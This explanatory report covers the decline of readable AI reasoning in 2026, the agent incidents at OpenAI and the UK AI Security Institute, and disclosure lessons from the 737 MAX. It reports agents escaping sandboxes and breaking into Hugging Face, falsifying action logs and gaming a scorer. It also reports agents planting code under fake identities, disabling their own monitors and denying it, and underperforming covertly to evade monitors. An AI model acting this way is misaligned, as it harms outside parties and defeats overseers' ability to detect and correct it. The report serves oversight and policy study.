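Astra did too well for the usual method to estimate its time horizon precisely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested it on 37 benchmarks from the same suite, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them. The usual method plots success against the time people need for each task, fits a curve, and takes the time horizon as the point where success falls to 50%. Astra did so well on the longer tasks that the curve was nearly flat, and a small change in the data could move that point by hours. The fit to short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on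 the plausible range.

To get a usable number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks lasting two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from eight minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra had scored almost perfectly gave 9.2 minutes. The researchers themselves guessed 15 to 40 minutes. A reader objected that nobody knew Astra would score zero on longer tasks, and that the data supported only a figure above eight minutes.

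Astra's scores on the individual benchmarks are more informative than any single horizon, because its ability without written reasoning is so uneven.

| Answering without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
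| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The lookups matter most for monitoring because each step depends on the result of the one before, and transformers were expected to need text for such work. Astra got every lookup problem right, including chains of ten steps. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* likewise found Astra much better than Sol at questions that require several facts in succession, although Astra still got some of them wrong.

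Astra's score on competition mathematics also rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. The numbers contained no reasoning, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute before it answered. A long text therefore does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer.

The UK AI Security Institute made its own estimates with mathematics problems. Its first, in September, was about 30 minutes, according to Mowshowitz, and by December the figure was 40. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Institute's findings, says that Astra solved problems without writing out steps, including problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models had reached only about six. If the horizon had kept doubling once a year, as in Redwood's tests, going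 from six minutes to 40 would have taken nearly three years.

The Institute warned in September that contamination might have inflated its estimate. Some of the test problems, or close relatives of them, may have been in Astra's training data, so it could have remembered answers instead of working them out. Mathematics is also one of Astra's better subjects, and the same test with crosswords would look far less alarming. But contamination would have to affect many unrelated benchmarks to explain the whole improvement, so only the exact number of minutes is in doubt.

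### Recurrent depth and the dispute over the cause

Just before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique that could make less of the model's thinking visible. Commentators identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Such a model is also called a looped transformer.

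A hypothetical ordinary transformer with 60 layers runs the computation for each token through them once. If the developer instead ran the middle 40 layers three times, each token would get 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 layers of consecutive computation, more than twice as much, with no additional parameters. None of the intermediate results would appear as text. Looping therefore raises the limit on a transformer's unwritten serial work, because that limit grows with the number of layers it runs.

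The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quickly warned in *Red Alert* (2026) that techniques of this kind might make monitoring difficult or impossible. He argued that OpenAI was about to cross a line highlighted in the 2025 paper on monitorability. Mowshowitz was more measured, writing that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal. A model that loops a few times still has to write things down eventually, but one that could loop indefinitely might not.

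OpenAI has given a different explanation for the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. It is "quite confident" that architecture changes did not cause the difference between Astra and earlier models, and "fairly confident" that grading the chain of thought directly did not create significant pressure. Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, attributed the loss to a jump in intelligence.

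Critics doubt that this fully explains the decline. Mowshowitz argues that greater capability should have produced a smaller decline, in line with earlier models, and that nobody appears to have predicted one this large. In March, more reinforcement learning had made models worse at controlling their reasoning, but Astra got better at it as its reinforcement learning continued, so something about the training had evidently changed. Mowshowitz also suspects that the pre-training data contributed, since it may now include many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought. A model trained on those descriptions could learn that companies read its reasoning.

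Mowshowitz also observes that the decline is concentrated in tests where a model might have a reason to hide its reasoning, such as tests of destructive actions. This pattern may be a sign of concealment, but OpenAI's finding that Astra writes less explains some of the same results. If the model can misbehave in a test without much reasoning, that test will show a large drop whatever the motive.

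The possible remedies depend on the cause of the decline. If recurrent depth or some feature of the training is responsible, a developer can remove it. If readable reasoning declines because models become more intelligent, as OpenAI says, developers can avoid the loss only if they stop making more intelligent models. OpenAI's explanation puts less blame on the company, but it is worse news for overseers. Mowshowitz thinks that if it is correct, monitoring of this kind would be unlikely to last another year.

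OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the decline in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure monitorability, and has now warned against a race into unmonitorability. A company that gives up some readable reasoning for a better model puts pressure on its competitors to do the same.

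### OpenAI's study of November 2026

On 10 November OpenAI published a broader study of how the stages of a model's development affect monitoring. Pachocki and colleagues measured no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, and looked for what increased each.

No-CoT capability rose as base models, the models that come out of pre-training, got better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens it is

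perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁))

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

The connection likely exists because people often write down results without the working. When an answer immediately follows a problem, a model has to find the answer in a single pass to predict the next word. A model that gets better at this also gets better at reasoning without writing out the steps.

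This finding is much more troubling than an accident in the training code would be, because pre-training exists to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. The author asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Perplexity alone may not be the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. The correlation would still let a developer estimate, before the later stages of training, how much the finished model might do without a chain of thought.

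Some architectural changes also improved no-CoT reasoning in OpenAI's study. In September, the company had ruled out architecture as the reason for Astra's greater controllability, and the study does not contradict that. But OpenAI had also reported that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability. If architecture can raise no-CoT capability, and that capability is connected to controllability, recurrent depth might have contributed indirectly to Astra's controllability. OpenAI's critics could therefore be partly right even if the system card is entirely accurate.

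Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability in at least some training runs, the reverse of the reassuring trend in March. The March result came from a small model trained on mathematics, and frontier models now learn from a much wider range of tasks. Training on text written by other models can also increase controllability, which gives some support to the worry, raised after the training accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, that one model's habits may pass to its successors.

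The study's two measures are indirect. A model might be able to control its reasoning but never use that ability against a monitor, or it might solve only harmless problems without written reasoning. Even so, OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability and to monitor a model's internal activity instead of its text. Training that rewards informative reasoning, such as Anwar's, might also restore some of the lost readability, but so far it has worked only on much weaker models than Astra.

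### The UK AI Security Institute's findings of December 2026

OpenAI's figures cover only its own models, but on 2 December the UK AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release testing of models from more than one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected monitorability to decline, but wrote that some of the decline was faster than they had anticipated.

The Institute also tested controllability by asking models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. That limit is encouraging for overseers of long, difficult tasks. However, the models were following explicit instructions, and the Institute gave no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

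The Institute also tested monitors that see only a model's actions, which overseers would have to rely on if reasoning became unreadable. It asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach and do. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model, which the Institute identified only by the code name DERWENT.

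The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The Institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The Institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The sandbox result weakens the argument that overseers can watch a model's actions once they can no longer read its reasoning. OpenAI found in September that Astra's actions were somewhat easier to interpret than Sol's, so the two organisations' results differ on how well action monitoring still works. Their tests used different models and tasks, and the Institute's monitor had to recognise a successful escape from the actions alone.

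## Agent incidents of 2026: reasoning read during and after the event

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute attacked outside organisations or deceived real people, although nobody had asked them to. Both organisations kept records of the agents' written reasoning, but neither had a monitor reading it at the time. Ordinary security tools raised the alarm, and investigators read the reasoning afterwards.

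### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to test whether a model could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to its technical report on the incident, the agents exchanged messages through a shared internal server, found a way onto the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained passwords and keys, some internal data and four private collections of code.

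METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to see what was happening.

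| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents on the server |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that someone has gained administrator access, and take it offline |
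| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks ExploitGym from running |

OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning at any point. It already monitored the reasoning of models its staff used for coding, but it had paid less attention to research work such as this test. The alert of 19 July came eight days after the break-in began and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. By then Hugging Face, which had no access to the intruders' reasoning, had cut them off.

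OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI revised the monitor after learning what to look for. An earlier alert also might not have prevented the break-in, because staff already knew on 27 June that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network, and they let the test continue.

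### What the agents had written

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove success. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained the wrong way, so they searched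 Hugging Face for clues about the scorer.

OpenAI had no such check, so hundreds of agents had attacked a company largely because of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade them. Network logs could have shown what the agents took, but not that they held this belief.

The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the results would be useful to the other agents, whom they were generally inclined to help. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the model's training runs and found that agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate, and that the more serious cases had increased sharply as training went on. OpenAI had rewarded some of this behaviour without noticing.

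In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent falsified the record of its own actions by making it show one command while the computer ran another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, intended to fool the scorer and not human readers, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR does not know why, but suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, OpenAI's restraint helped oversight, because the reasoning openly described a deception that could have misled an investigator who trusted the list of commands.

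METR's researchers could not read all this material themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credit. Sol missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis, though the researchers noticed no lies.

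A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, which helped end the attack. METR could not find out why they stopped, and it could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut that model down. Outsiders have much less evidence than METR did, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty passages of reasoning word for word.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

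The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure less than two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at simulated hacking challenges, with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten attempts, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten attempts to the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts overall.

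In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and pressed a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so detection depended on the agent doing something that looked unusual from outside. An agent that had deceived the same people over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

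In places, the reasoning made the agent's intentions clear. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows a second fake account commenting that the code was safe. In its reasoning, the agent had planned to delay that comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The comment alone could have passed for an honest review. But the diagram labels the reasoning as summarised, so readers of the report do not have the model's exact words.

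The reasoning was much less helpful for judging whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

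The model's claim about a simulation is harder for a monitor to handle than an open plan to cheat, because a monitor that believed it would have had a reason to let the attack continue. The claim might be a sincere mistake or the kind of motivated reasoning that Baum predicted. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model wrote about a simulation in its reasoning.

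### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had interfered with its safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. One agent then falsely denied weakening it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent had tried too hard to finish its job, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

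OpenAI could establish that the agent's denial was false, but it still did not know whether the agent had tried to deceive anyone or had simply described its earlier work inaccurately. A developer would need to respond differently to those two failures.

Readable reasoning is no protection if the agent can disable the monitor that reads it. The monitor therefore has to run on systems that the agent has no permission to change, and staff need a separate warning if the monitor stops working.

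### Transcripts and flight recorders

Accident investigators used the flight recorders from the two MCAS crashes much as METR used the agents' transcripts. They could reconstruct what MCAS had commanded from the recorded sensor readings and stabilizer movements, but the recorders did not help the crews during the flights. The agents' reasoning likewise did not help overseers while the two July incidents were happening, because nobody was reading it at the time.

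A transcript has some advantages over a flight recorder. The investigators of flight 302 had to infer each MCAS activation from its effects and needed Boeing's design information to explain it, whereas the agents had written down many of their reasons next to their actions. AISI could also put Mythos 5 back into the same situation and question it, but pilots who recreated the accident in a simulator could not show what the original crew had been thinking.

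A flight recorder is more trustworthy than a reasoning transcript in other ways. MCAS could not edit the recorder's data, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. MCAS also followed fixed rules, so once investigators knew them, they could explain every activation. AISI's researchers read pages of reasoning and were still unsure what Mythos 5 had believed.

The biggest difference is that AI reasoning is easier to turn into a warning. To give pilots a useful alert about MCAS, Boeing would have had to design and certify the alert, then install it on every aircraft. OpenAI's agents were already producing text that a monitor could read, and the company was running such monitors elsewhere.

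### Reading the reasoning live

Both organisations have since expanded their monitoring. After the incident, AISI said it was introducing real-time monitoring that could flag or block unauthorised actions during a test. In October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work on monitoring and containing the agents it tests, and it no longer gives them internet access by default.

OpenAI extended its reasoning monitors to the training and testing of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page, at any hour, someone who can end the experiment. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, staff would probably have stopped the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

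OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's tool use also alerts staff who can stop the work. The company paused any internal work that did not meet its new requirements until the work complied. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the parallel system for customers' use of Astra takes significant computing power.

OpenAI's timeline of the break-in gives some idea of whether these limits are short enough. On 11 July, an agent had prepared the file for the first breach by 03:12 UTC. It uploaded the file at 04:35, and Hugging Face's system disclosed confidential data at 04:38. If a monitor had flagged the preparation at 03:12 and staff had used all the time the new rules allow, they would have paused the agent at 04:12, 23 minutes before the upload. If the monitor had flagged only the upload, the pause would have come at 05:35, almost an hour after the disclosure.

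Live monitoring on this schedule therefore depends on the agent revealing its plan well before it acts. OpenAI introduced the system for Astra just as it found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning.

### Pausing an agent

A crew can't pause an aircraft in flight. They have to keep flying even after switching off a faulty system, and the pilots of flight 302 had only seconds between some of MCAS's commands. A developer can usually pause an AI agent working on a computer between steps, save its text and files, and take hours to read them before letting it continue or shutting it down, though the main drawback is the delay.

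A developer can also check each action before it happens, because an agent affects the outside world through commands that other software carries out. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews commands that need extra permissions, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI had not used this reviewer for ExploitGym. It later tested the reviewer on some of the runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

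UK AISI says monitors are meant to stop an agent before it can cause harm. Pausing the agent later may achieve little, because a pause cannot recall a message that someone has already read or make stolen data secret again. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. An overseer who checked their reasoning once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

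Stopping an agent also leaves in place whatever it has built. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared server and used it to regain administrator access. At AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had created. OpenAI's pause in early July failed because the company restarted its tests before it understood what the agents had been doing, and the agents were back on the internet within a day.

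An operator also has to find every copy of the agent. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives by 23 July, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

Holding every command until a monitor approves it would deal with fast and irreversible actions, but it would also slow down the agent's harmless work, so developers have an incentive to hold only the commands that look dangerous. Uploading a dataset gave the agent a way into Hugging Face, but people routinely upload datasets there, and a reviewer who saw only that command would have had little reason to stop it.

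## Disclosure duties after the 737 MAX and for AI reasoning

Outsiders who want to monitor or investigate an AI agent depend on its developer for access to the agent's reasoning. Boeing once had similar control over information about MCAS. It had no record of sharing its worst simulator result with the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to do so. In December 2020, the US Congress changed the rules for aircraft manufacturers. OpenAI has published a good deal about how readable its models' reasoning is, but it chose what to publish.

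### What aircraft manufacturers must disclose

The U.S. Congress (2020) passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act 21 months after the second crash. Under the Act, a company that holds or seeks a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design, must give the FAA "safety critical information" if the aircraft is an airliner or other large aircraft. The first item listed covers any system that, "without being commanded by the flight crew", operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or airspeed, which closely fits MCAS. The company must explain the system's design, its purpose and the ways it can fail, even if the FAA has delegated certification work to the company.

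Several other duties in the Act correspond to something that went wrong with MCAS.

| Duty in the Act | What happened with MCAS |
|---|---|
| Report any failure that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic | Boeing recorded a test pilot's "catastrophic" result in six internal documents |
| Report any handling problem that needs software to meet the rules | The FAA wrote 88 papers on issues with the MAX, none specifically about MCAS |
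| Report discoveries and design changes that materially alter earlier information | The official who approved removing MCAS from the manual did not know about the redesign |
| List all known new systems and planned changes in one document at the start | Employees discussed presenting MCAS as a revision of speed trim |

The FAA must also ensure that flight manuals describe how a system that acts without a pilot's command works and what the crew should do if it fails or behaves abnormally. Boeing had argued that pilots who knew the runaway stabilizer procedure did not need to know about MCAS, but under the Act, giving pilots only the procedure is not enough. Pilots still receive less information than the regulator, because manuals need not include the manufacturer's safety assessments or its full list of dangerous failures.

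Another section deals with assumptions such as the expectation that pilots would recognise and stop a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. If a design feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA may not delegate review of the feature's safety assessment until the agency has validated the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. Routine tasks are exempt.

Under the disclosure rules, as the U.S. Code recorded them after the Act passed, the FAA can fine a company up to $1 million for each knowing violation, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. When setting the fine, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. If someone knowingly makes a false statement about this information on a manufacturer's behalf, the FAA must revoke any airline pilot's certificate that person holds and may also fine them.

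A fine of $1 million is small for Boeing, which had agreed to pay Southwest that much for every MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. The word "knowingly" also limits the penalty. The managers who approved MCAS said they had not known about the worst simulator result, and Forkner may not have known about the redesign when he asked to remove MCAS from the manual. When knowledge is scattered across a company like this, the FAA may struggle to prove a knowing violation. The duties to report changes and to list new systems in one place are probably more useful here, because they help bring the scattered information together.

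### How the MAX changed before it flew again

The FAA cleared the MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, a month before the Act passed. According to its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) required changes to MCAS as well as a better manual. MCAS now ignores a reading from one angle-of-attack sensor if it differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.

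Boeing also added a check between the flight control computers, which can detect and shut down a false stabilizer command whether or not it comes from MCAS. The AOA Disagree alert now works on every MAX. Before each aircraft returned to service, its operator had to test both AOA sensors with a fixture that held each vane at a known angle. A similar test should have revealed the 21-degree error on the Lion Air aircraft.

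Boeing revised or added eight procedures in the flight manual, including those for a runaway stabilizer, unreliable airspeed and disagreement between the sensors. The FAA added training on MCAS, and pilots had to complete new simulator training before flying the aircraft again, The Washington Times (2020) reported. Boeing had designed the MAX partly to avoid requiring simulator training. Boeing and the FAA also tested the changes in a simulator with airline crews chosen to represent a range of experience.

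The new manual and training give pilots the description of MCAS that the Lion Air crew lacked. But the crew of flight 302 had received a warning and still crashed, and the redesign addressed that problem too. The FAA set out to ensure that no foreseeable stabilizer failure would make the aircraft's safety depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure, so pilots are now much less likely to need the description urgently.

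Someone overseeing an AI agent is in a weaker position if the agent's reasoning is the only warning and there is little time to act. A limit on what the agent can access, like the new limit on MCAS, would reduce the harm done if the overseer missed a sentence in its reasoning.

### Who can read a model's reasoning

Airline pilots anywhere can look up MCAS in a manual, but access to an AI model's reasoning varies much more, even between models from the same developer. Researchers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, but Duzan and Stickland received only summaries from the later Claude 4.5 models. Access to the reasoning of OpenAI's recent models has depended on who requested it.

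| Reader | Reasoning available |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full text |
| METR and Redwood Research, investigating the Hugging Face attack | Full text of about 1,300 transcripts, of which they could publish thirty passages |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testing GPT-6 Astra | Raw text in some tests, and summaries in others |
| Customers using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface | Summaries, not always supplied |
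| Hugging Face, during the attack | None |

In a review of Astra included in OpenAI's system card, AISI reported that the interface did not consistently supply reasoning summaries. Up to 80% were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. AISI had planned to monitor such tests partly by reading the summaries, and it warned that this might not work if the gaps continued after release. When a summary is missing, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the service failed to supply it or the model wrote almost no reasoning, as Astra does more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

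Even a complete set of summaries would lose some of the evidence. In OpenAI's early coding experiments, the model's wording revealed its cheating, and a summary may replace a phrase like "Let's hack" with something more neutral. The full text can also be hard to read. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in the later turns of a long task.

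Developers have reasons to withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it might contain dangerous details that the model left out of its answer. Korbak and colleagues also worry that making it public could push developers to train the reasoning to look safe. These reasons apply much less to sharing the text with a regulator or a vetted evaluator who agrees to keep it confidential.

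The customer is the overseer most like a pilot. A company that gives Astra access to its files bears the consequences of the agent's actions, and its staff may be the only people who can stop it immediately, yet they see at most a summary of its reasoning. Unlike the Lion Air crew, though, they have someone else watching, because OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use on customers' behalf and has access to the full reasoning.

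That protection depends on OpenAI's view of what is urgent. Its monitoring system gives each problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage the company's own services and hide its actions, Astra had some success in avoiding the highest priority. A customer might also care about something OpenAI's monitor would not rate as serious, such as an agent reading salary records it did not need.

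### What developers disclose by choice

OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability on the day it released the model, and the system card includes some quite damaging results. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On a set of coding tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

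OpenAI published its own unfavorable results without an accident forcing it to, which compares well with Boeing's treatment of its simulator result. Publishing is in one way better than the disclosure Congress required of aircraft manufacturers, because outside researchers and customers can read the results, not only the regulator.

However, the outside check on those results was limited. AISI had little time with Astra and could not finish testing its monitorability as an agent, so it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. By comparison, the FAA's review of the MAX took more than 60,000 staff hours. That was an exceptional effort after two crashes, but it gives some idea of how much work a thorough independent examination can require.

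OpenAI also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* noted that the company had not explained how it might define that limit. As an exception to the promise, OpenAI could accept a further decline if it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its tests.

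The same passage in the system card mentions other kinds of monitoring, such as reading a model's internal activity or having it confess. If these methods worked well enough, a developer could therefore lose most of its models' readable reasoning and still argue that it had kept such a promise, and that outcome might be reasonable. But Korbak said at Astra's release that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

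One company's limit would also do little to restrain its competitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, as saying it is in everyone's interest to "agree on shared bounds for monitorability" to avoid a race to the bottom.

### Incident reports and logs

The AI laws of several US states mainly cover what developers must publish in advance and what they must report after something goes wrong. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, the same maximum that Congress set for a knowing violation by an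 aircraft manufacturer.

Reporting an incident quickly is of limited use if nobody keeps the evidence. State AI laws require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report an attack on time without keeping the agents' reasoning. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from the agents' reasoning why the agents had carried it out.

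The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components, so that people can monitor the risks. The Stack suggested that Astra's lower monitorability might therefore deter some European customers. But a log can record every command an agent runs without recording its reasons, and even logged reasoning may be uninformative. Similarly, requiring a flight recorder does not ensure that an aircraft's systems produce signals investigators can interpret.

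### Accountability without readable reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue for something stronger. They say that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents had sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of another company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

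O'Keefe and Winter call the Hugging Face attack a conspiracy. Among people, that word implies an agreement and a shared purpose, which are hard to establish from network traffic alone. The investigation supports their case. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's part of it, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation". METR could correct OpenAI's account of the agents' motives only because the reasoning was readable and OpenAI let outsiders read it.

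Some kinds of accountability do not need readable reasoning. A court could order a developer to pay for damage without establishing why its agent acted, much as an owner may have to pay for damage done by a dog. Readable reasoning may also leave the most important question unanswered. AISI's researchers had pages of Claude Mythos 5's reasoning and still could not tell whether it knew that its targets were real. The case for readable reasoning is stronger when the aim is to prevent another incident, because a developer that does not know why an agent attacked someone may fix the wrong problem.

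### The cost of a rule

Preserving readable reasoning might make models more expensive or less capable. Delaney and colleagues expect that a design that does not reason in human language might match the performance of current models at a lower cost. All developers might be better off if everyone kept readable reasoning, but a developer that fears the others will abandon it has a reason to do the same. How much coordination is needed depends on how much a developer loses overall by staying monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. A small loss might require only a voluntary agreement between companies, while a large one might call for national law or an international treaty.

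Aviation had a milder version of this problem. While Boeing was competing with Airbus for sales, its employees worried about the consequences of a new name for MCAS. A disclosure duty that binds every manufacturer reduces that pressure, because a company no longer loses business by being more candid than its rivals. The duty works only if someone can check compliance. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to verify how AI developers preserve monitorability before the need arises. They also want outside researchers to look for ways to monitor the designs that replace readable reasoning, in case developers abandon it anyway.

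### The difficulty of writing one

A legislator who wanted to set a minimum standard for monitorability would first need a reliable way to measure it. OpenAI acknowledges that monitorability depends partly on the monitor, so a developer could raise its score by using a smarter monitor without changing the model. The forum post *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open problem* calls the tests by Guan and colleagues the most comprehensive available, but says it remains unclear how far monitors can be relied on to catch everything that matters.

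Even simpler properties give different results when different organizations test them. On OpenAI's test of whether a model can control its reasoning on request, Astra scored 60.9% and Sol 16.1%, for reasoning chains of similar length. On AISI's test, they scored 93% and 48%. Both tests provided useful evidence of a large increase from Sol to Astra, but if a law had set a ceiling of 40%, Sol would have passed on OpenAI's test and failed on AISI's.

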